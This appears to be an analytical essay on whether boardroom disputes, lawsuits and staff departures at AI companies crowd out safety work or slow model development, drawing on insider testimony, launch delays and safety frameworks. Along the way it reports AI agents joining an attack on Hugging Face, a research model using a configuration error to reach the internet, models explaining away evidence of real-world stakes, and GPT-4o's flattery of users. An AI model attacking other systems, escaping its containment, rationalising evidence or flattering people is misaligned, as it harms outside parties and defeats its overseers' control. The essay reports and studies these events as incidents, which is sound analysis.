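The outside review also had limits, because OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, to examine only the events of July 7 to July 13 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). That period begins on the day the tests resumed, so all three warnings fell outside it. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) called the new details scary and the limits of the investigation terrifying.

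Within that week, METR and Redwood had good access. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning, and let them talk to staff, so they could explain why agents joined the attack. Nobody has published anything similar about the employees. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's report contains essentially no reasoning by its employees. By contrast, the Deepwater Horizon inquiry quoted messages David Sims and John Guide sent each other in the days before the blowout.

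The gap has ordinary explanations. On-call staff deserve some privacy, and engineers may report mistakes more freely if they know the company won't publish their names. OpenAI also had legal reasons to be careful. Its outside lawyers took part in the response, and it hired experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to assist them. American companies often hire investigators through their lawyers, which can help keep the findings out of court. California sued OpenAI over the attack less than three months after the report came out.

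Small choices of wording can also change how much a company admits. In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response." In a blog post published the same day, it came closer to admitting fault, writing that the signals "should have" and that weaknesses in how it escalated warnings had contributed to the incident.

A company's first account of an incident can also be wrong. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures and said its models seemed to have believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew the claim about the models' beliefs in a later assessment, after finding that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. It said it had been in a hurry to disclose the incidents. Anthropic also found the January incident, which its first search had missed, while gathering records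 for an outside review by METR.

Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader than the review OpenAI commissioned. It covers records from outside the weeks of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. An investigator with this access could ask who was too busy to read a warning, though METR mainly studies how models behave.

Such reviews also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety employees, including Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact, and Mikita Balesni, who had worked on the investigation. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. OpenAI said all three had broken its rules on handling information, and it did not link the firings to METR or to the incident, according to Forlini.

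In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to the company's safety bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the investigation was "without precedent" and that OpenAI was developing its internal policies as it went along. They feared the company would use their dismissal to reduce outside auditors' access, although Altman had promised in September to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Whoever is right about the firings, an employee who saw something odd in May now has more reason to hesitate before telling an auditor.

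## What executives and employees say about time and priorities

Most of the insiders who have criticized safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic did so after leaving. Some complained that staff had too little time, others that staff had too little authority or that leaders had the wrong priorities. The complaints about time are closest to the crowding-out claim, but that claim also depends on whose time was short and what took it up.

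### Too little time

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week before the model's launch that May. Anonymous employees said that leaders had set the launch date and invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one said. OpenAI denied cutting corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful. According to techyes' *Openai safety concerns agi*, the company told The Verge that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

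An anonymous member of the Preparedness team told the Post that a week had been enough to finish the tests, but agreed that the schedule was tight. The figure of one week is fairly reliable because both sides gave it. Nobody knows what the testers would have found with more time, so it is unclear whether a week was enough for thorough testing.

The testers were short of time because OpenAI's leaders had picked a launch date, which shows how executives' priorities can leave employees without enough time. The leaders had other business that spring, since Musk had first sued in February and new directors had joined the board in March, but the employees complained about the launch date.

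David Robinson gave a fuller account of overwork in October 2026, when he resigned from OpenAI and explained why in The Atlantic. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports that in three and a half years there, he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models. Heَ therefore oversaw reports for an average of one launch every three and a half months, or more often if he took on this work after joining. He wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thought necessary.

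Robinson wondered whether he should have stayed and fought for changes to the company's staffing and culture. But Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting that we seldom had the chance to consider big changes". Repenning's firefighting model predicts a similar pattern, in which work on the next launch displaces work that would improve later ones. Some of the sprinting was safety work, because each launch needed a safety report. If a company releases models faster, its safety staff can end up mostly writing reports.

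Robinson's account is strong evidence that a shortage of time hurt safety work at OpenAI. But launches used up the time, so capability work, rather than governance friction, crowded out safety work.

He also wrote that he had never met a colleague with experience of keeping airplanes, nuclear reactors or the financial system safe. When the managers studied by Lo and colleagues were short of time, they concentrated on what they knew best. If other people do the same, a company with no staff from those industries would tend to neglect the slow planning that the industries rely on. Hiring such staff might not be enough, though. BP's process safety specialists at Texas City had little influence.

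In one episode from the essay, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after the attack on Hugging Face, but they soon failed again, according to 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese-language article about the essay. A monitoring system raised an alarm but did not shut the model down, and two and a half hours passed before someone stopped the training run by hand. Training continued by default while people worked out what to do, and the article does not explain the delay. It is unclear whether OpenAI's 30-minute limit for checking serious alerts applied to this one.

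OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. He also listed changes under way, including better real-time monitoring and more work with outside evaluators. OpenAI did pause some training that summer, but only after its agents had attacked another company. A pause after a failure does not answer Robinson's objection that fixing problems as they appear "guarantees periodic failures".

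### Too little authority

Korbak and colleagues, the three safety employees whom OpenAI fired around the time Robinson resigned, warned in their letter that "fear and unclear rules" could hold back safety work, but did not complain of overwork. They asked the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety organizations. They also alleged that OpenAI had punished them for speaking up about safety or working with outside researchers, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI denied this and said it had not abandoned its safety commitments.

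Unclear rules can also use up leaders' attention. An employee who is unsure whether she may show a test result to an auditor has to ask someone, and in the queue example each such question makes the queue longer. If she expects a slow or bad answer, she may say nothing. A clear rule would save her managers' time and make her more likely to speak up.

This testimony comes closest to describing governance friction, since an internal investigation and abrupt firings take up time and unsettle the remaining employees. But the harm that Korbak and colleagues describe comes from employees' fear, which could be just as strong under a chief executive with plenty of free time.

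### The wrong priorities

When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that "much more of our bandwidth" should go to preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring, preparedness and the effects of AI on society, as Axios reported. "Bandwidth" here means the whole company's capacity for work rather than management attention, and he was objecting to how OpenAI divided that capacity. He also wrote that he had disagreed with the leadership until they reached a "breaking point", according to Fortune (2024), which suggests that the leaders had heard his case and rejected it.

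The computing power his team reportedly received supports this reading. A New Yorker investigation, summarized by Tech Brew, reported that the team got only 1% to 2% instead of the promised 20%, and on the oldest hardware. OpenAI still had time to deliver the rest, which could explain part of the gap but not the old hardware.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit a month before Leike, told Fortune that safety staff were "individually giving up" as OpenAI focused more on products. The same complaint was still common two years later. When researchers left both OpenAI and Anthropic in February 2026, 10News' *AI safety shake-up* asked whether commercial pressure was beginning to outweigh safety commitments.

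Tech Brew reported that Altman told The New Yorker his "vibes" did not fit much of traditional AI safety thinking. He may disagree about how to achieve safety, though the remark sounds like an admission that he values it less. According to Axios, he and OpenAI had decided that the best way to reach a safe future was to give many people access to the technology, so that they could get used to it and expose its flaws quickly. A leader who believes this will see fast launches as part of safety work. Robinson was criticizing that belief more than any lack of concern.

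Jacob Coxon, who had researched how to train models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said that neither company was acting responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as writing that staff at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He wrote that staff at Anthropic understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that no rival would be as responsible.

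The priorities explanation covers companies whose people care too little about the danger and companies whose people care but feel unable to slow down. In Coxon's account, people at Anthropic already think about the danger a great deal, so giving executives more time would change very little.

Two employees who had stayed at Anthropic partly agreed with him. Samuel Marks, who leads a research team there, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, Anthropic's leaders have not overlooked the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning AI systems much smarter than people. More attention from executives would not be enough to fix that, because nobody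 knows how to align such systems.

Nolan quotes no official reply from Anthropic to Coxon. She reports that executives at both companies deny that safety and capability inherently conflict. They argue that more powerful models usually follow users' intentions better, but accept that the consequences can be worse when such a model goes wrong.

### Few critics mention disputes

As reported, Leike, Robinson and Coxon blame launches, rivalry and priorities, and none of them blames a boardroom fight, the restructuring or a lawsuit. Leike's omission is the most telling, because he would have known if the crisis over Altman's firing had badly disrupted his team's work. He left only six months after the board fired Altman, and his co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, had voted for the firing.

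Still, the critics' silence is weak evidence that disputes weren't a major cause of poor safety decisions. If they were, and each departing critic independently had a one in four chance of noticing this and saying so, there would be a 42% chance (0.75³) that three critics would all leave it out.

Employees also see little of what distracts a director. A researcher whose director rushed through a report might never learn that the director had spent the day with lawyers. People who resign in protest usually name causes they can hold someone responsible for, and it is hard to blame anyone for a crowded calendar.

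Insiders nevertheless say that safety work lost time to products, which leaves less for the crowding-out claim to explain. Defending the claim would require evidence that disputes made the sprint worse, for example by leaving fewer executives free to question a launch date, and no insider quoted here says they did.

### What executives say about their own time

Executives rarely say how they divide their time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a partial account in February 2026, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he spent a third of his time, or perhaps 40%, on keeping the company's culture good. He explained that Anthropic had grown too large for him to be involved in every detail of its models and products. The CEOs whom Bandiera and colleagues studied worked an average of 50 hours a week, and in a week of that length Amodei's estimate would come to between 17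 and 20 hours.

Those hours could help safety, because employees who trust their leaders are more likely to bring them a strange result. Nobody did that during the pressure test on the Deepwater Horizon. But Amodei gave no figure for the time he spends on evidence about dangerous models. Attention to culture also did not prevent overload further down at Anthropic, where reviewers of training tasks were falling behind that same spring.

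In March 2026, Altman made his clearest statement about his time, telling staff that he was handing over safety and security to concentrate on money and infrastructure. That August he told TIME that "getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum", according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026). The two statements are compatible if he trusts the people he handed safety to. But the remark to TIME ranks his goals without showing how much time he spends on each.

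OpenAI's actions that summer are more informative. It put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, while it tested stronger safeguards. That was a sacrifice for a company whose chief executive had just admitted to TIME that it "fell behind" in research. On August 28, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, Nolan reports. The safeguards may have been ready by then, or the new run may not have needed them.

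OpenAI was also ending projects, including its Atlas web browser and a partnership with Disney, to focus on its main business. That should mean fewer decisions for Altman, but eWeek points out that the company was still pursuing custom chips, consumer devices and humanoid robots. Business Insider had also counted 14 executive departures from OpenAI in 2026 by late August, and each left the company's leaders with a job to fill or divide up.

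Executives' own estimates of how they spend their time are a poor substitute for the daily records that Bandiera and colleagues collected. A chief executive who talks to a journalist also has an audience in mind. In 2026 both Altman and Amodei were preparing to take their companies public, so each had reason to look careful and ambitious.

### Employees who describe careful work

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who helped build OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, left the company in 2025 and published a mostly positive account of it that July. He wrote that everyone he had met there was trying to do the right thing. He thought OpenAI took safety more seriously than people who read its critics might guess. He said many people there worked on practical risks such as self-harm and biological weapons, but that much of their work was never published.

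French-Owen also described building and launching Codex in seven weeks, working late nights and weekends. A contented former employee and a disillusioned one agree about the pace but not about whether it does harm. French-Owen worked on a product and did not describe how leaders made decisions about any dangerous model, so his evidence is mostly about his colleagues' intentions. Robinson also conceded that his former colleagues "try to make good choices", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026).

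The best testimony that leaders made time for safety comes from people OpenAI had just fired. In a letter, Korbak and colleagues wrote that until that week they could raise concerns and disagree openly. They counted the company's work with outside auditors that summer among their proudest achievements. One of them, Mikita Balesni, was trying to get AI companies to agree to keep their models' reasoning readable, and according to the letter, he discussed this with board members and top executives.

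If that is accurate, some directors found time for a long-term safety question while the company was dealing with the Hugging Face attack and the reorganization of its safety teams. Balesni had a reason to stress these conversations, since they suggest he had permission for what he did. But people who have just lost their jobs have little reason to flatter their employer, which makes the praise more believable.

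### Who speaks, and what they stand to gain

Employees who quit are not a random sample of the workforce. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, written after a wave of resignations in 2024, observed that most employees seemed content and that jobs at OpenAI were still in high demand. Content employees have biases too, since many own shares, and people who doubt a company's approach may never apply.

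Lawfare argues the opposite, that resignations by safety researchers are unusually good evidence. People who believe AI could be catastrophic give up perhaps their best chance to prevent a catastrophe when they leave a leading company, so they would leave OpenAI only if it had abandoned its commitment to safety work. Leike's case weakens this argument, because he joined Anthropic within weeks and continued similar research there. Thinking he could do more good elsewhere would have been enough reason to leave.

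Some employees who stayed also worry about the pace of development. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed a letter calling for tools to slow down automated AI development, according to Nolan. Signing a letter is easier than resigning, so it is weaker evidence of how strongly each person feels.

Former employees' financial interests can affect what they say about a company. 凤凰网 reported that after Robinson's essay appeared, some readers demanded that anyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience disclose how many shares they hold and have sold. A former employee who still holds shares loses money if criticism lowers the price, while one who has sold them does not have that reason to hold back. Robinson acknowledged hiring a public relations firm and said that the decision to speak was his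 alone. OpenAI used its exit agreements to threaten departing staff with the loss of their shares if they criticized the company, until Vox revealed this in May 2024. Because of that threat, silence from people who left before then does not show that they were satisfied.

The most useful witnesses would be people who saw the same kinds of decisions made in quiet and busy months. Sandhini Agarwal, the former chair of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, left the company two months after the Musk trial. She may be able to say whether leaders read the group's reports less carefully during the weeks Altman was in court.

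## Whether internal turmoil slows capability work

Launch dates are public, so researchers can use them to test whether turmoil slows capability work without relying on what former employees remember or choose to tell. But outsiders seldom know the planned date, and they often have only the company's explanation for a delay.

The table lists the main delays relevant to the claim. Several had nothing to do with governance friction, but they are easy to mistake for its effects because they happened around the same time as lawsuits, departures or reorganizations.

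| Disruption | Work affected | Delay | Stated or reported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's firing, November 2023 | OpenAI's GPT Store | Late November 2023 to January 2024 | The crisis, plus improvements to the product |
| The same crisis, then departures in 2024 | OpenAI's Orion model | Mid-2024 to February 2025 | Weak gains from larger training runs |
| No clear link to any dispute | Google's LaMDA chatbot | 22 months from announcement to public launch | Safety standards and Google's reputation |
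| Meta's reorganization, from May 2025 | Llama 4 Behemoth | April 2025 to fall or later | Training problems |
| US government order, June 2026 | Two Anthropic models | 19 days off the market | Export controls |
| Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | OpenAI's reinforcement learning runs | Two weeks for some, longer for the largest | Decision to strengthen safeguards |
| A model's internet access, September 2026 | Training of OpenAI's most capable models | 11 days | Decision to strengthen security |

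### The GPT Store

Only the GPT Store's delay has a stated cause that matches the claim that internal turmoil slows capability work. On November 6, 2023, OpenAI announced that customers could build their own versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, and that it would open a store for these GPTs. The board fired Altman 11 days later. At the end of the month, OpenAI emailed the people building GPTs to say that it had delayed the store until early 2024 because "a few unexpected things have been keeping us busy," according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI delays launch of online store for custom chatbots*.

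The store opened on January 10, about six weeks late. That is long for a five-day crisis, since leaders in the queue example clear a lost week's backlog in a little over two weeks. The December holidays may explain part of the delay. According to Reuters' *OpenAI delays launch of custom GPT store to early 2024* (2023), OpenAI was also still improving GPTs in response to feedback.

OpenAI was also short of computing capacity. Three days before the firing, it stopped accepting new ChatGPT Plus subscribers because it could not keep up with demand, and it did not reopen sign-ups until mid-December. Opening the store would have added to that demand. The crisis probably delayed the store, but it might have opened late anyway, and the widely reported firing was an easy excuse for the delay.

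### OpenAI's models after the crisis

OpenAI did not release major models more slowly in the year after the crisis. It had announced GPT-4 Turbo just before the crisis, almost eight months after GPT-4. GPT-4o followed six months later, in May 2024, and the first version of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, came out four months after that. These models differ too much for the gaps between them to measure progress precisely, but there is no sign of a slowdown.

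OpenAI hoped Orion would be its next big advance, but the model was late. Microsoft had expected it around mid-2024, according to OODA Loop's *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive*, which excerpts a December 2024 Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI released it in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, at 15 to 30 times the price of GPT-4o (Fortune, 2025).

*What caused OpenAI's $19.6 billion pivot* (Nusca, 2025) cites two former employees who said that OpenAI had originally planned Orion as GPT-5. The company struggled to make it much better than GPT-4. OpenAI had improved its earlier models largely by scaling up pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data), but this was no longer working as well.

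Anthropic had similar trouble without a boardroom crisis. In 2024 it said it was working on a large model called Claude 3.5 Opus, which it had still not released by May 2025, according to Dow Jones' *Meta Is Delaying the Rollout of Its Flagship AI Model* (2025). Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* suggests, based on how the two companies handled these models, that neither model performed especially well. Since both companies were late with the same kind of model and only one was in turmoil, the delays probably had a shared cause.

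Orion had already missed its expected date when chief research officer Bob McGrew, research executive Barret Zoph and Mira Murati announced on September 25, 2024 that they were leaving OpenAI. Hetzner (2024), in *Sam Altman says it's relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams*, reports that only three of the company's 11 founders remained by then, one of them on sabbatical. These departures could have delayed Orion further.

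### Damage that might take years to appear

Release dates from 2024 cannot show harm that takes longer to emerge. *Is OpenAI OK?*, an essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, argues that OpenAI had presumably settled the plan for GPT-5 before the crisis. If the company had lost the people with the best judgment about which research to pursue, it could spend years carrying out existing ideas and reporting higher revenue, and only later miss the next important idea.

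Altman's comments to TIME in August 2026 are somewhat consistent with the idea that internal turmoil slows capability work. He said that "specifically on pretraining in research, we fell behind where we wanted to be," according to eWeek, and admitted mistakes in product direction. Anthropic's reported annualized revenue had passed $65 billion, compared with about $40 billion for OpenAI.

He did not blame the 2023 crisis or the departures, at least in the remarks eWeek quotes. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* offers a different explanation, that OpenAI chose to put more computing power into post-training (the later stages in which a model learns to reason and follow instructions) because it gained more there for the same effort. A company that moves resources away from pretraining can fall behind in it without any turmoil. The departures might have influenced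 that choice, since Ilya Sutskever and other early believers in bigger pretraining runs had left, but this is speculation.

According to the essay, OpenAI was probably either fine or already in irreversible decline, with few possibilities in between. The outcome looks more like something in between, since OpenAI fell behind, by its own account, and then released a model as capable as Astra. The claim of slow decline is also hard to refute unless its supporters say in advance how long it should take. Even if OpenAI had been ahead of everyone in 2026, they could have said that the damage had not shown up yet.

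### Google's caution and Meta's weak model

Google had a capable chatbot well before ChatGPT. It announced LaMDA in May 2021 but let the public try it only in limited demonstrations. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, two of the researchers who worked on LaMDA, had pushed for a public release, and that executives had refused because it did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. In December 2022 Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that wrong answers posed a greater risk to Google's reputation than to a start-up's.

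Google had internal disputes in those years, including a public fight over the departures of two leaders of its AI ethics team and DeepMind's talks about independence, but neither seems to have held LaMDA back. The main change came in November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT and Google risked losing ground by waiting. Less than four months later, Google opened Bard, a chatbot built on a version of LaMDA, to the public. It had not yet merged its two AI laboratories, so that source of friction was still there.

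LaMDA could not launch without approval. Executives considered the request and turned it down, so the delay came from their judgment rather than a lack of time to decide.

At Meta, model delays came before the first reorganization, the reverse of the order the slowdown claim predicts. The company had repeatedly delayed the Llama 4 models because they did worse than expected on technical tests, according to MT Newswires' *Meta Platforms Plans to Debut Llama 4 AI Model in April* (2025). Meta released two smaller models that April, but it moved its internal target for Behemoth, the largest, from April to June and then to fall or later, as engineers struggled to improve it enough to justify a release. Dow Jones reported on May 16 that senior executives blamed the team and were considering management changes "as a result." The first reorganization came later that month.

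Turnover is a more plausible cause than the reorganization, because it came before the delay. Of the 14 researchers who wrote the paper on the first Llama model in 2023, 11 had left Meta, and a different team had built the later versions. The company could have lost useful experience as a result, though the new team might have struggled even with the original researchers' help.

The reorganization may still have ended work on Behemoth. The New York Times reported in July 2025 that teams had stopped running new tests on the model after Meta announced its superintelligence lab. Even that would not necessarily be a loss of progress, since abandoning a disappointing model can speed up work on the next one.

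### Pauses that someone chose

OpenAI's longest training delays of 2026 were deliberate. After the attack on Hugging Face, the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and tests continued while the company's largest planned run was on hold. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research."

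OpenAI's restrictions on Astra that August may be the first public example of a leading AI company slowing a model specifically because of hacking risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Outsiders can't tell how long the restrictions delayed Astra, because OpenAI had not announced a release date.

Deliberate pauses are weak evidence about whether disputes slow capability work, but a shortage of attention can prolong them. After the attack, OpenAI reviewed its research workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume, and it moved safety and alignment work to the new secure systems first. On August 18 many of Astra's workloads were still waiting, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI chose to stop that work, but how quickly each workload restarted must have depended partly on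 how many engineers and managers were available.

A second pause began around September 20, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Training resumed on October 1, after 11 days (Radar Digital, *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*, 2026). During the pause, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and its always-on agents. Counting launches alone would therefore have made September look unusually productive, despite the pause in training.

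Altman expects more delays of this kind. In Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), he said OpenAI would probably be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety." If he is right, it will become harder to distinguish delays caused by internal disputes from safety pauses. Companies will also be able to cite safety, a flattering explanation, when a model is late for some other reason. That explanation was credible in August 2026 because outsiders knew about the attack and OpenAI had just said that Astra might be Critical.

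The US government imposed Anthropic's best-known interruption of 2026. According to Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls on June 12 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic restored them on July 1. The order affected who could use the models, but there is no public evidence that it slowed the training of new ones. It must have taken up much of the leaders' time, so an outsider could easily blame a later delay on distraction even if the order itself had caused it.

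### People who leave and build rivals

Turmoil at one company can also speed up its competitors. Dario Amodei, whom Tech Brew describes as a former safety lead at OpenAI, left with several colleagues around the end of 2020, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic, which became a second strong laboratory in the field. The loss did not stop OpenAI from building the leading model of its day, GPT-4, which it finished training in about August 2022, according to *Is OpenAI OK?*.

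Anthropic at first tried not to speed up the AI race. It trained an early version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. But a rival can add pressure before it launches anything. The New York Times reported that some OpenAI executives pushed for ChatGPT's release in November 2022 because they worried that other companies would release chatbots first. By 2026, Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, was one of the leading products for software developers, and OpenAI was shifting staff and computing power to its own coding agent to catch up.

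People who left OpenAI in 2024 founded two more companies. Sutskever left in May and founded Safe Superintelligence. By September it had raised $1 billion, which Hetzner noted was about $100 million per employee. Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab, and Zoph joined her. Others moved between existing companies, including John Schulman, another OpenAI founder, who went to Anthropic in August 2024 and to Thinking Machines early the next year.

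How much these two companies sped up the field is less clear. Safe Superintelligence said when it started that it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligent system, so launch dates cannot show its progress. Thinking Machines' first product was a tool for adapting existing models. Splitting up a strong team also has drawbacks, because each new company has to build its own software and find its own computing power, and its researchers stop sharing results with their former colleagues. Some people who left have also gone back, including Zoph, who returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

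However, departing founders bring in investment, some of which might otherwise have gone outside AI. They also spread knowledge of which methods work. Anthropic's example suggests that the effect on the whole field can be large and positive, but it is one case, and people often remember start-ups that succeed more than those that fail.

Crises only partly explain why these companies were founded. Well-known researchers could raise money easily in 2024, and Altman called the September departures amicable. There was no fight over who ran Google when De Freitas and Shazeer left in 2021 to start the chatbot company Character.AI. They left after Google had refused to release their work.

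### Dropping side projects

A company can also speed up by cutting projects. In March 2026 Altman told staff that OpenAI would close its video app, Sora, which employees had called a drag on computing resources, The Information reported. The decision led Disney to abandon a planned $1 billion investment. Later that year OpenAI combined the product and computing teams behind ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. In July its business revenue passed its consumer revenue for the first time, according to eWeek.

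Altman announced in the same message that OpenAI had completed initial development of its next major model, codenamed Spud, so closing Sora cannot have helped with that stage. The closure could have freed computing power for later training and for Astra.

After Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's models on major tests, Altman told employees in a December 2025 "code red" to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 less than two weeks later. Schmitter's opinion piece *OpenAI Declared Code Red. That's Everybody's Problem* (2025) treats the model as a product of the emergency and argues that OpenAI rushed it at the expense of safety. But companies cannot train a model like GPT-5.2 from scratch in two weeks. The code red could have brought the launch forward or shortened the final checks, and an earlier launch would then look like faster progress even though the research had not sped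 up.

If refocusing works, some disputes could speed up capability work by forcing leaders to decide what matters most. But none of OpenAI's recent cuts clearly came from a dispute, and competition with Anthropic and Google explains them well enough.

### How to test the claim properly

A sound test would measure how late projects are, not how often companies launch them. This requires the launch date planned before the turmoil, because leaders often set a new date afterward and then meet it. Companies rarely publish such dates. Meta never publicly committed to one for Behemoth (Nusca, 2025, *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*), so outsiders know about the delay only from leaks. Unhappy employees probably leak more than contented ones, which would make delays at troubled companies look more common than they are.

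The researcher also has to allow for delays that affect everyone. If a project's slip is its actual date minus its planned date, then:

effect of turmoil = (slip during turmoil − usual slip) − (other companies' slip in the same months − their usual slip)

Suppose a company and its competitors are usually 3 weeks late. During a dispute at the company, it is 10 weeks late, while its competitors are 8 weeks late because a training method has stopped working well. The estimated delay from the dispute is (10 − 3) − (8 − 3), or 2 weeks, rather than the 7 weeks found by looking at the company alone. This correction matters for cases such as Orion and Claude 3.5 Opus.

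The formula works only if the dispute doesn't affect competitors, but OpenAI's crisis drew Anthropic's leaders into merger talks. Competitors may also hire the people who leave. If those hires speed up the competitors' work, the formula overstates how much the dispute slowed the company.

The researcher should treat deliberate stops separately. Documents from the time could show whether someone stopped a project because of evidence about its dangers. If so, the researcher would count only the days it waited after meeting the conditions for restarting. The researcher should also decide in advance when damage from turmoil is expected to appear, perhaps within three months for a product like the GPT Store and two years for a new generation of models.

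Testing whether turmoil slows capability work requires a measure of progress that marketing decisions do not affect. The computing power used to train each flagship model can mislead because it leaves out experiments. GPT-5 took less computing power to train than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more to develop once experiments are included. Because spending measures effort rather than results, a better measure would be monthly scores of a company's best internal model on a fixed set of hard tests, if the company recorded them and the tests did not become too easy.

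Even with all this information, there may be too few launches to tell whether disputes delay them. Suppose launch delays have a standard deviation of about 6 weeks and a dispute adds 3 weeks on average. A simple comparison would need about 63 launches during disputes and 63 in quiet periods to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. David Robinson worked on 12 launches at OpenAI in three and a half years. At that rate, the company would need more than 36 years to have that many launches.

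Small steps in capability work, such as starting a training job, happen far more often than large ones. An AI company's computing clusters normally record when each job was submitted and when it began. With OpenAI's records, a researcher could check whether fewer large jobs started between November 17 and 22, 2023, than in the weeks before, and how soon the number recovered. Because Thanksgiving fell on November 23, the days before Thanksgiving in other years would make a fairer comparison.

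## Rules that protect time for safety decisions

An AI company can protect its safety decisions during busy periods without first measuring how much harm those periods do. It can settle some questions in advance, choose a cautious default, give the decision to someone with fewer distractions, or review a reorganization before it starts. Some laws now push companies to adopt such rules. But the rules take time to write and follow, and most have been used in AI for only a short time.

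### Deciding in advance what a test result means

A threshold in a safety framework saves leaders' attention by letting them make part of a hard decision when they are less busy. Long before a dangerous model exists, they decide what a given level of danger would require. When the test results arrive, they only have to judge whether the model has reached that level.

OpenAI's thresholds worked roughly this way in August 2026, when the company paused some work on Astra within a day of concluding that the model might be Critical. The framework required a slowdown until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Nobody had to spend that week arguing about whether a model so skilled at hacking needed more protection. OpenAI acted on suspicion alone, 25 days before it announced that Astra was Critical.

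OpenAI's leaders might have paused the work even without the framework, because the company had learned less than three weeks earlier that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

The threshold also left open the harder question of which safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, as OpenAI's rules require. OpenAI reported that in tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Leaders could have decided beforehand whether a rate like 91.5% would be enough, but the framework gives no figure.

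In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue that companies should set numerical levels of danger in advance, along with the numerical level of protection each one requires. They graded 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic had the highest, at 34%.

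For governance, which includes risk culture, audits and board oversight, the median score was 20%. A company that copied the best governance practice of each of its peers would have scored 75%. This gap was larger than for any other part of the frameworks. Immature science is unlikely to explain it, because other AI companies had already adopted the practices.

Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. Leaders then have to work out what to do from scratch in the week the results arrive, so the framework saves them no attention. Most companies also scored near zero on looking for dangers they had not already listed, so their thresholds would not have caught a problem like GPT-4o's flattery.

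Stelling and colleagues graded companies' written frameworks, not their behavior. A company may still act carefully under a vague framework, or ignore or rewrite a precise one.

### Why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to require matching safeguards for any model that reached a set level of ability, and Anthropic had committed to pausing if it did not have them. Version 3.0, a rewrite from February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic now publishes safety goals, grades its own progress toward them, and writes a Risk Report every three to six months.

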